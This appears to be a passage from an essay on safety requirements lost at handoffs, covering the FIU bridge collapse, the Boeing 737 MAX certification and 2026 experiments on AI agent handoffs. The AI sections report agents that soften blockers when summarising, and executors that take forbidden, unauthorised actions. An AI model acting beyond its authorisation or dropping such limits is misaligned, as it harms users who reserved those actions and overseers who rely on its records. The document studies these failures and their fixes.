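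These omissions covered where and when the bridge was weakest. The span was standing alone, without the tower and second span that would later have braced the north joint.

Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans had been "verified by independent review" and met state and federal requirements. The certification made no exception for joints or construction stages, so recipients could tell that a review had taken place but not that it had left out the calculation that mattered.

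The state relied on that review as the independent verification of the design, and described its own review as "high-level", with no calculations. It also let FIGG submit the nearly finished plans without the reviewer's paperwork, which should have included a list of the reviewer's comments and FIGG's answers. If that list had not mentioned the joints, someone might have asked why. FIGG was in a better position than the state to know what the review had left out. Ayub argues that FIGG should have realised that the reviewer had not checked the stage at which the bridge fell. If the reviewer's account of the negotiations is right, FIGG also knew that the reviewer had not checked the joints.

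State engineers had raised the right issue. According to their draft minutes of a June 2016 meeting, they told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding forces between members during every phase of tightening the bridge's steel. FIGG replied that the final design would verify the stresses at each step. It noted that the state had marked its other written comments "for information only", but still answered some in technical detail, saying they required no changes to the foundation plans. The final plans did add steel tendons to the deck, as the state had suggested.

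The NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at every joint, and thought such a rule might have prevented the collapse. It would deal with this omission, but a certificate that also had to list what the reviewer left out would help with omissions that no rule anticipates. An AI pipeline that records only "approved" has the same weakness, since reviewing agents miss errors too. (That comparison is an inference.)

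### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February, workers removed the temporary supports, and the span carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud cracking sound and found a crack at the foot of member 11. Bolton, Perez sent photographs of the cracks four days later, asked whether the designer had expected them, and singled out one crack. FIGG replied on 7 March that the locations shown in the photographs were unclear and that it expected MCM to seal the cracks near member 11.

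After the move on 10 March, workers released the tension in two steel rods inside member 11, as the plans required. The cracks then grew to more than half an inch wide, over 40 times the width that engineers commonly accept in reinforced concrete. Some were three or four inches deep, and Florida generally classed any crack deeper than half an inch as structural.

On 12 March MCM sent FIGG 16 photographs and called some of the cracks "rather large and/or of concern". FIGG's design manager answered the next morning that "As of right now, we do not see this as a safety issue". By that evening FIGG had "confirmed that this is not a safety issue".

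The assurance soon reached people who had not seen the reasoning behind it. On 14 March Structural Technologies, the firm that worked on the rods, told MCM that the engineer of record needed to analyse the bridge before any more work. MCM replied that the firm had misunderstood and that FIGG had confirmed the cracks "on the diaphragm", a beam across the end of the deck, were not a safety issue. FIGG later said that its call with MCM on the morning of 13 March had been about that beam, not the joint with member 11. An assurance about cracks in the beam was now helping to justify work on the joint.

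FIGG's email that morning also stated as fact that the cracks had "not grown in size" since Saturday. MCM's staff had reported that the cracks were getting larger, and Ayub faults MCM for not correcting the statement. But FIGG says MCM told it by telephone on 13 March that the cracks had grown, so the error probably misled anyone who had only the email more than it misled FIGG.

### The meeting on 15 March

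At about 8 a.m. the engineer of record went up to look at the cracks. An hour later FIGG presented its assessment to FIU, the state, MCM and Bolton, Perez. According to Bolton, Perez's minutes, the engineer said the cracks looked "more significant in person than on the photographs", a remark that does not appear in FIGG's minutes.

Ayub reports that the engineer admitted FIGG's calculations could not reproduce the cracks, so their cause was unknown. Bolton, Perez said the cracks were lengthening daily, but the engineer still maintained that they were not a safety concern. It's hard to see what could have justified that confidence, since the calculations behind it did not predict the cracks.

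FIGG's remedy was to tighten the rods in member 11 again, to 280 kips each. Bolton, Perez asked for a written plan and an independent review before the work began. It then learned that the crew was already preparing. Its specialist inspector was not on site, so it sent two employees to watch. The job should have waited for the plan and the review, but nobody, including Bolton, Perez, stopped it.

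The tightening made things worse because member 11 leaned so far over that a tightened rod pushed the member's foot outwards about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed the foot down. A tension of 280 kips produced about 238 kips of sliding force and 148 kips of pressing force. The span fell at about 1:46 p.m., just after workers finished.

Bolton, Perez recorded in its minutes that FIGG had "assured that there was no concern" about the span over the road. FIGG recorded in its own minutes that "no one expressed concern" about it. Both statements could be literally true. The inspector could cite the designer's assurance, while the designer could say that no one else had raised a concern.

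### Who could have closed the road

Several parties had some power to act. The reasons in the last column are partly inferred from their contracts and messages.

| Party | What it saw or reported | What it could do | Why it accepted the assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGG | Inspected the cracks; reported no safety concern | Direct a road closure through its engineer of record | Trusted its own evaluation |
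| MCM | Photographed the cracks; told FIGG that some were large | Stop its own work; request lane closures | Left the judgement to the designer it had hired |
| Bolton, Perez | Sent three crack reports; said the cracks were lengthening | Suspend work or close the road, acting with FIU and the state | Treated assessing the cracks as the design-build team's job |
| FIU | Photographed the cracks; attended the meeting | Suspend the work | Had no professional engineers on its staff |
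| The state | Photographed the cracks; attended the meeting | Close the road on its own authority | Had no inspector on site and had left daily management to FIU |

Closing the road was practical. The state had closed the whole road five days before the collapse to move the span, and MCM had permission to close two lanes until late April. Six of the eight lanes were open when the span fell.

Unlike the pharmacist in the infusion-pump example, these parties knew about the problem. There was no responsibility gap in the strict sense, because several of them had a duty to protect the public and the means to do it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that each organisation seemed to reason that the engineer of record would bear the blame if anything went wrong. That is a plausible reading of the messages, though Landsberg admitted that the "why" was "more elusive" than the "what".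 Having one clearly answerable engineer may have made it easier for the others to keep quiet.

Ayub calls MCM's deference unreasonable and says that Bolton, Perez should have recommended closing the road whatever FIGG thought. OSHA had already cited five firms for seven workplace-safety violations and proposed penalties totalling $86,658, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2018).

### FIGG's objections

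FIGG rejected OSHA's findings as "factually inaccurate", according to *OSHA Investigation Slams FIGG for FIU Bridge Collapse* in the trade publication ENR. In July 2019, OSHA amended its report to remove a sentence accusing FIGG of failing to give Louis Berger documents at three stages of the design, but it kept the findings about the weak design and the cracks.

FIGG's engineer of record also told the NTSB that tightening the rods needed no outside review because it returned the span to its "pre-existing condition" and so was not a design change. Investigators disagreed. The span now rested on different supports, the cracks had grown, and the upper part of the joint had shifted north, and tightening the rods could not reverse those changes.

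FIGG also insisted that the bridge was redundant, meaning it could survive the loss of a part, because it contained many separate steel rods and tendons. The NTSB agreed that the steel was there but said the load still had only one path to the ground. It also conceded that designing for a 5 per cent higher load, the usual allowance for a bridge with a single load path, would not have prevented the collapse. The mistake about redundancy may have mattered more in the final week, since engineers who think a bridge can survive losing a part have less reason to clear the road beneath it.

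The NTSB recommended that Florida's agreements with local agencies require immediate closure of the bridge and the road below when structural cracks first appear during construction. The road would stay closed until supports could carry the bridge's entire weight. Cracks would then require closure even if the designer could not explain them or thought them harmless. But the recommendation gives the duty to the engineer of record, the inspector, the design-build firm "or" the local agency, so each could still wait for another to act.

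## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: a design that changed after its safety was assessed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Boeing had assessed the software's hazards years earlier, then made the software much more powerful. Some of the documents meant for the regulator still described the version Boeing had replaced, whereas at FIU the reviewer never checked the joint that failed.

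### What the software did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS was active only when the pilots flew by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too steep an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

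Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and on the Ethiopian flight, about 59 degrees higher. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS restarted five seconds later if the false reading persisted. On the Lion Air flight, it restarted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter its last few movements.

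A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault just before, and had landed safely after cutting the power to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew seem to have cut the power too, but the recorded data suggest it was back on when MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for an Air Force tanker. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version used two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. A pilot could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

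### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed the MAX's version of MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly, and limited it to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's final accident report, which AirInsight quotes, gives the same 2.5-degree limit.

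Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a fault within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reconstructs the reasoning. The review's members came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it by:

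0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that. But the redesign made the four-second assumption matter much more, as the time MCAS needed to reach its limit shows:

old limit: 0.6 ÷ 0.27 = 2.2 seconds

new limit: 2.5 ÷ 0.27 = 9.3 seconds

Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped within four seconds, so a pilot who took longer than that to respond would have faced no additional movement. Under the new limit, a pilot who took ten seconds would face more than twice as much movement as one who took four. This comparison is an inference that assumes both versions moved at the same rate. The first automatic movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds.

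Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slow to respond. In November 2012, before the redesign, it simulated an unwanted activation at high speed, where even a small stabiliser movement has a large effect. One test pilot responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in FAA terms normally means losing the aircraft. A Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that not every pilot would react in time. One slow response is weak evidence of how often airline pilots would be slow, but it was a good reason to test the assumption further.

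Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal "coordination sheet" between 2015 and 2018. It told the House committee that it could find no record of sending any of them to the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer and one of the leaders who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known about the result either.

### Where the four seconds came from

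The figure was originally an instruction for test flights. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before reacting, and manufacturers apparently turned this into a prediction about airline pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it. The three-second delay dated from at least the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than the standard one second. Boeing could point to the FAA's guidance, while the FAA relied on Boeing's assessment, and neither had to show that the figure was right.

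Boeing's simulator tests also made the pilots' task easier than it would be in service. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. The NTSB notes that on the real flights, the bad reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. None of the crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

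Because Boeing expected a quick response, it rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four hazard classes. It did not consider that serious enough to require a second sensor. For conditions outside the normal range it used the next class, "hazardous", which allowed a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing reached that figure by multiplying the chance of a failure by the chance, taken as one in 1,000, that the aircraft would be in those conditions:

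1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

So the system itself could have a failure rate a thousand times the headline figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this method non-standard because, in its view, the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights.

In December 2015, an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after the redesign, another asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty. A colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately", but it did not do so in either crash. Participants in a meeting that month discussed false readings and decided against a redesign, partly because MCAS was "small in comparison" with other systems that would react. Boeing later told the House committee that its experts had judged crews able to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

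### Which documents kept up

Boeing revised its own engineering record on the day of the redesign. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the NTSB, it did not keep the documents for the FAA as up to date.

| Document | What happened after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Boeing's internal coordination sheet | Boeing added the 2.5-degree limit but found no record of sending the sheet to the FAA |
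| Hazard rating for MCAS | Pilots tried the change in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating |
| Certification plans | Boeing did not update them for the low-speed extension |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | Boeing did not update it for the low-speed extension |
| Safety analysis of the stabiliser | Boeing sent a revision in November 2016; the FAA accepted it and delegated approval to Boeing |
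| Safety analysis of the flight-control computer | The FAA sent back a January 2017 revision for corrections and delegated final approval to Boeing |
| Pilots' operating manual | The FAA let Boeing remove references to MCAS |

Boeing did re-evaluate the hazard rating, but its tests still left out the alarms that a bad sensor would cause, so they could not show how much those alarms would slow a pilot down.

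A safety assessment is valid only for the version it assessed. After the redesign, someone needed to revisit the rating, the assumption about pilots and the FAA's documents together, and no one seems to have had that job. When the committee's staff asked Teal who at Boeing would tell the FAA about a change to MCAS, he named no one in the part of his reply that the committee quotes, saying only that "the certification plans would have to be updated".

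Boeing as a company had to show that the aircraft met the rules, and it had the knowledge to do so. Inside the company, though, this came closer to a responsibility gap than the Hyatt or the FIU bridge did. Leaders who approved the redesign didn't know about the ten-second result, and the committee found no specific requirement for those who did know to tell the FAA. An AI pipeline could fail in a similar way if one agent edited a plan after another had approved it, unless the software cancelled the approval whenever the plan changed. (The comparison is an inference.)

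### What the FAA's staff knew

Boeing maintains that it told the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in test flights. The Transportation Department's Inspector General partly agreed in 2020. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the finding that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. But key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not know about it, and Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing the change. Both accounts can be true, because telling one FAA office did not inform the others.

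The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment; the details, including important assumptions, stayed in the coordination sheets. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, even the summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

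About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official to ask permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, and later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

Boeing's motives remain in dispute. In 2013 its employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. Boeing says it repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS and that the speed-trim description was technically accurate, and it acknowledges that it's difficult to know whether the later omissions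 were deliberate. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The international review found that documents were outdated before the committee did, so that finding doesn't depend on the committee's view of motive.

In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". If that was correct, Boeing could give the regulator incomplete information without breaking a rule.

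### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid these "authorised representatives", but they were supposed to put the FAA's interests first. At least four of them wrote, reviewed, approved or received copies of the coordination sheets with the ten-second result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA about it. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was also an authorised representative and could have raised it with the FAA, but put the question to colleagues at Boeing.

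By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself, which is common worldwide. It also heard of signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives. It believed direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

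That may be right, but FAA engineers would have needed more than the documents they received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review itself concluded that those documents would not have shown which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

### Recommendations and reform

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo any MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alarm that could accompany the fault, and then to improve the design, procedures or training where needed. It wanted the same from other airliner manufacturers and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also called for sound methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring manufacturers to use and document them. Finally, it called for standards for cockpit systems that show crews which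 problem to tackle first, and then a requirement to install them.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further on late changes. Its members asked manufacturers to justify the response time for each failure, and also suggested "feedback paths" for reconsidering safety and human factors throughout development. Although better evidence about pilots would correct an assumption that was wrong from the start, feedback is needed to correct one that was reasonable until the design changed.

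The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists four required design changes, including new software to prevent erroneous MCAS activation. Boeing's revised MCAS uses both sensors.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and to report later changes that would materially affect what they disclosed. It also directs the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers of modified airliners to assess each significant change using realistic pilot response times, update the assessment after further significant changes, and give FAA staff the underlying data and assumptions. In August 2024 the FAA issued a broader rule standardising safety assessments of aircraft systems, including flight controls.

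The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2021) made 14 recommendations after auditing the MAX's certification, and in June 2026 it still listed two as open. One is for the FAA to improve how approvals are documented by the group that agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. The other is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, which determines how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards.

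The act requires an assessment to be updated only for changes that the FAA considers significant, so someone still has to recognise that a change matters. In 2013, Boeing employees were already planning to present MCAS as an addition to something the FAA knew.

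## An experiment in which AI agents weakened safety requirements while passing them on

Investigators of the Hyatt walkways, the FIU bridge and the 737 MAX had to work out from documents and testimony what each handoff had lost. Researchers who study AI agents can instead rerun a handoff with one thing changed. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a requirement that ruled out an action, had them pass it on in different ways, and recorded what the next agent received and did. When the requirement was passed on directly, the next agent always obeyed it. When the handoff left approval for the next agent to deal with, that agent took the forbidden action in 61 per cent of runs.

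### A reviewer, a writer and an executor

The tasks were invented office requests involving restricted documents, customer data exports, sharing outside the company, policy exceptions, audit log changes and the scope of approvals. Each had a goal, a rule, a short list of possible actions and a blocker that prohibited at least one of those actions.

Each run had three steps. First, a model acting as reviewer read the whole task, including the policy, and had to identify the blocker. It did so in all 1,296 main runs, so none of the later failures occurred because the reviewer missed the problem. A second call to the model then turned the finding into a handoff record, such as a summary, plan, ticket or note. Finally, an executor read that record and chose an action from the list. The executor could also see the goal and some accompanying notes, but not the full policy or whether anyone had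 given approval.

The results depend heavily on the executor's instructions, which were to treat the handoff record as authoritative. The executor had to take the safe alternative if the record contained an explicit blocker, but could go ahead if it contained only a caveat.

### The four parts of a blocker

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker by four fields: its stop status, the unmet condition, its owner (the authority who can resolve it) and a fallback. In one of their examples, a ticket, which is a record of a request in a company's tracking system, has been copied. The original ticket's approval does not cover the copy, but the summary tells the next agent to use the existing approval. The wording below is invented to fit that description.

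| Field | What the next agent learns from it | Reviewer's finding | After the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | The action is blocked | "Blocked. Do not grant access on this ticket." | Missing |
| Unmet condition | What has to happen first | "The approval is for the original ticket and does not carry over to this copy." | "Use the existing approval." |
| Authority | Who can resolve it | "The data owner must approve the copy." | Missing |
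| Fallback | What to do in the meantime | "Leave access unchanged and request approval." | Missing |

The summary still mentions an approval, and the approval exists, so a reader looking for made-up facts might find nothing wrong. What has disappeared is the rule that nobody may act until someone approves the copy. Something similar happened at Boeing, where people relied on a hazard rating after the design it described had changed. (Sun and colleagues write only about AI agents, so the comparison isn't theirs.)

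The first note in the infusion-pump example, "Do not start until a pharmacist confirms the concentration", had a stop, a condition and an owner, but lacked the fourth field, a fallback. An agent trying to get on with the job therefore had nothing else to do.

Sun and colleagues scored the record and the action separately. They counted a record as preserved if it still made the action depend on resolving the blocker. They counted it as weakened ("deactivated" in their terms) if there was positive evidence that it no longer did, for example because the blocker had become a caveat or something to check later. Two of the 1,296 records fit neither definition. A record could count as preserved without naming the owner, and a separate measure tracked whether all four fields were present.

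A forbidden action was any choice the blocker ruled out. If the experiment had used only this second score, a damaged record followed by a safe choice would have looked like a success.

### Results of the main runs

The direct handoffs in the first row were the controls. In most of the other conditions, Sun and colleagues added something that might lead the writer to soften the blocker.

| Handoff condition | Runs | Weakened records | Forbidden actions |
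|---|---|---|---|
| Direct handoff (four control groups) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| A similar past case offered as precedent | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Apparent agreement among colleagues | 120 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| A deadline | 120 | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker raised after a plan was in place | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
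| Repeated compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated compression in a format meant to keep the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Leaving the approval to the next agent led to the most forbidden actions, 73 in 120 runs. In one such case, the reviewer finds that an old note does not count as current authorisation. The handoff record includes the note and an instruction for the executor to sort out authorisation, but doesn't name anyone who can give it. The executor can't carry out this duty because it can't see the policy or the approvals. The reviewer had that information but has finished its step. This comes close to a responsibility gap in the sense used for the pump.

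Repeated compression weakened nearly every record but led to about half as many forbidden actions per run as leaving approval open. If every forbidden action followed a weakened record, as the executor's instructions imply, about 79 per cent of weakened records led to one when approval was left open, and 33 per cent after compression. One possible reason is that an agent told to deal with an approval may think the decision is its to make, whereas a very short summary is just vague. The comparison is rough because the two conditions belonged to different groups of runs, each with its own controls.

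A separate test varied how heavily the model summarised, with 48 runs at each level. Light summaries weakened 25 per cent of records and led to no forbidden actions. Ordinary handoff summaries weakened all records, and executors took the forbidden action in 54.2 per cent of runs. At two heavier levels of summarising, they took it in 83.3 and 79.2 per cent of runs.

The test can't show that each extra handoff makes things worse, because the harsher versions simulated more handoffs and also presented the work as something everyone had agreed to deliver. A single call to the model wrote both the intermediate stages and the final record, so no message passed between agents. A real chain of agents might weaken the requirements more or less than the simulation did.

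### Putting the missing fields back

Sun and colleagues tested repairs in two ways. First, they generated new handoff records and restored no field, one field or all four, with 64 runs for each version. Second, they took 64 already damaged records, inserted all four fields or all but one, and gave each repaired record to two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per version.

Without any repair, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of runs in the first test and 85.2 per cent in the second. With all four fields restored, they never took it in either. The partial repairs had very different effects:

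| Field | Forbidden actions with only this field restored | Forbidden actions with every field except this one restored |
|---|---|---|
| Stop label | 0% | 7.0% |
| Unmet condition | 73.4% | 0% |
| Owner | 21.9% | 0% |
| Fallback | 10.9% | 0% |

Restoring only the unmet condition hardly helped. Executors still went ahead almost three times out of four, even though every record in that group stated what was missing. The stop label made the largest difference in both tests. When the repair left it out, executors recognised the blocker in only 40.6 per cent of runs, compared with 99.2 per cent for the full repair.

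The experiment's design partly explains these results. The executor's instructions made an explicit blocker decisive and a caveat harmless, so a stop label was bound to work well. Inserting the fallback also replaced the record's recommended action with a safe one. The repair without a stop label still contained a statement about the forbidden action, yet executors took that action in nine runs (7.0 per cent).

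Sun and colleagues also report that the full repair raised the share of preserved records from 4.7 to 100 per cent. This figure is weak evidence in the second test, because inserting the fields also set the flags that the scoring program used. The fall in forbidden actions is better evidence, because it depended on what the executors chose.

### Is it enough to name an owner?

Many organisations respond to a lapse by naming someone to be in charge. The Hyatt case gave some reason to doubt that this is enough, and so do the repair tests. Adding only the owner's name cut forbidden actions from 81.2 to 21.9 per cent of runs. Naming an owner identifies whom to ask, but it doesn't necessarily make clear that the executor has to wait for an answer.

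Leaving the owner out of an otherwise full repair did not change the number of forbidden actions. This doesn't show that owners are unnecessary, partly because many of the damaged records already named one. After the repair that omitted the owner, 56.2 per cent of the records still contained all four fields, so in at least that share, adding the owner would have duplicated information already there.

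The experiment also had no owner, such as a data owner or security officer, to review the request and approve or refuse it. An executor that took the fallback received a perfect score even if the request would then have waited indefinitely. In a real company someone has to resolve the blocker, and the longer it stays unresolved, the more people may want to work around it. An owner should matter most in that situation, provided that the owner hears about the blocker, unlike the pharmacist in the pump example.

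The measurement of ownership was also weak. Five AI judges reviewed a sample of 240 records. Pairs of judges agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a record named an owner, but the majority view matched the automatic scoring program only 65 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore make narrower claims about ownership than about weakening overall. They also consider the relative importance of the condition, the owner and the fallback unsettled.

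### A permission check at the last step

In another test, Sun and colleagues kept the 64 damaged records unchanged but varied what the executor had to do before acting. A visible reminder to check authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent. Three other measures each reduced them to zero: a strict instruction requiring authorisation, a lookup that supplied the permission status, and an instruction to request a person's approval.

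The proportion of weakened records was still 95.3 per cent, because every version of the test used the same records by design. A check of this kind gives one executor the information it needs for one decision, but anyone else who reads the record later gets the weakened version.

In the hospital, a pump that required a pharmacist's confirmation before starting would have prevented the overdose. But the settings would still have listed the concentration as 1 mg/mL, and an agent using them to calculate the next dose could have repeated the error.

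The test conditions also favored the checks. The lookup gave a ready-made answer, and in the last version the executor only had to ask for approval. The experiment did not measure whether a busy person would have read the request properly or accepted someone else's assurance, as the firms and officials in Miami did.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, tested permission checks on teams of agents as they worked on 600 office tasks. In each task, the user wanted some work prepared but reserved certain actions. For example, agents had to prepare a batch of supplier payments but issue none until the user approved. Xu and colleagues had a separate agent turn the user's original request into a rule for each tool, then checked every attempted action against those rules. This reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models they tested, and changed the share of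 tasks completed by at most 4.5 percentage points.

The experiment also tested a chain in which each agent could tighten the rules it passed on but not loosen them. This eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the actions the work required, because agents near the top could not foresee what those below them would need. Checking actions against the original request seems to work better than relying on what the agents have passed along.

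Checking against the original request may also help agents keep track of the user's limit. In teams led by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agents weakened or lost the limit in over 40 per cent of runs without the check and about 1 per cent with it. Perhaps a refusal reminded them of the limit. Sun and colleagues could not have seen this effect because their records were fixed before the check ran.

### Wording designed to cause trouble

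Sun and colleagues set out to produce weak handoffs, so the figure of 76.7 per cent measures how well one kind of framing worked on these models, not how often agents in ordinary use defer an approval or turn a blocker into a caveat. The researchers make no claim about how common the problem is in real workplaces. All their tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a fixed list of actions.

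The executor's instructions probably also raised the number of forbidden actions. The reminder to check authorisation nearly eliminated these actions, even though the executors and the records stayed the same. But the original instructions were not absurd. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI partly attributes overreach by GPT-5.6 Sol to the model's assumption that an action is permitted unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it.

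The scoring could also be questioned because it relied partly on judgements from the model that had written the handoff. The five AI judges help address this concern, since they didn't know which condition a record came from or what the executor had done. By majority vote, they marked 1.6 per cent of the control and format-preserved records as weakened, and 90.5 per cent of the others. They agreed with the scoring program 93 per cent of the time on whether a blocker could still guide action. However, under a stricter rule that required all four fields, they would also have failed 32 per cent of the supposedly sound records.

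The finding about weakened records is also more robust to labelling errors than the one about forbidden actions. If 20 per cent of the labels were wrong in the least favourable direction, the manipulated handoffs would still have more weakened records than the controls, but the difference in forbidden actions could disappear if 15 per cent were wrong.

### Differences between models

The main runs used MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was tested with and without extended reasoning. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, the share of weakened records ranged from 16.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4 per cent for V4-Pro without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7 per cent of its records but never took a forbidden action.

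A further 476 runs covered GLM-5, GLM-4.5-Air, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, with two reasoning settings for each of the last two. GPT-5.4 did best without extended reasoning, weakening 2.9 per cent of records and taking no forbidden actions. With extended reasoning, both figures rose to 17.6 per cent. Extended reasoning also raised the rate of forbidden actions for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from 43.1 to 58.3 per cent, but lowered it for V4-Flash, from 50.0 to 36.8 per cent. A company that changes its model, or even one of the model's settings, could therefore get very different results from the same handoff procedure.

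Sun and colleagues also rebuilt the experiment in AutoGen and LangGraph, two software frameworks for connecting agents. Direct handoffs again worked every time. When the handoff left approval to the next agent, executors took the forbidden action in six of eight runs in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph. Repeated compression weakened every record, and executors took the forbidden action in six of eight runs in AutoGen and seven of eight in LangGraph. These results suggest that the effect was not specific to the original software, but the replication reused the original tasks, executor instructions and scoring rules, and eight runs are far too few to estimate a rate.

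### Handoffs that nobody tried to weaken

No other team seems to have repeated this experiment exactly, but several studies from 2026 examined handoffs that agents wrote without being pushed towards weaker wording. Their results range from almost no loss to loss in most cases.

The lowest figures come from *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), which studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when their context fills up. On tasks held back for testing, 0.1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's recorded an approval or permission that the agent did not have. Invented restrictions were slightly more common, at 1.2 and 2.4 per cent. These are minimum figures, because the AI readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. They also cover rules that agents added, so a blocker left out of a summary would not count. Some cases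 still come close to a lost blocker, such as a summary that presented a withdrawn approval as valid. In an analysis that Chu had not planned in advance, replacing such sentences with neutral filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs.

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined limits on the use of private information, such as a remark that a fact was for the scheduler only. It scored how well these limits survived summarising, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all intact). Ordinary summaries scored about 0.80. Capping summaries at 25 words lowered the score to about 0.57, although the facts themselves nearly always survived. When the record contained only a vague phrase such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 73 per cent of cases. With explicit restrictions, all three models in the study did so in less than 15 per cent of cases. This fits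 the result for the stop label, and here it didn't depend on telling an executor to ignore caveats.

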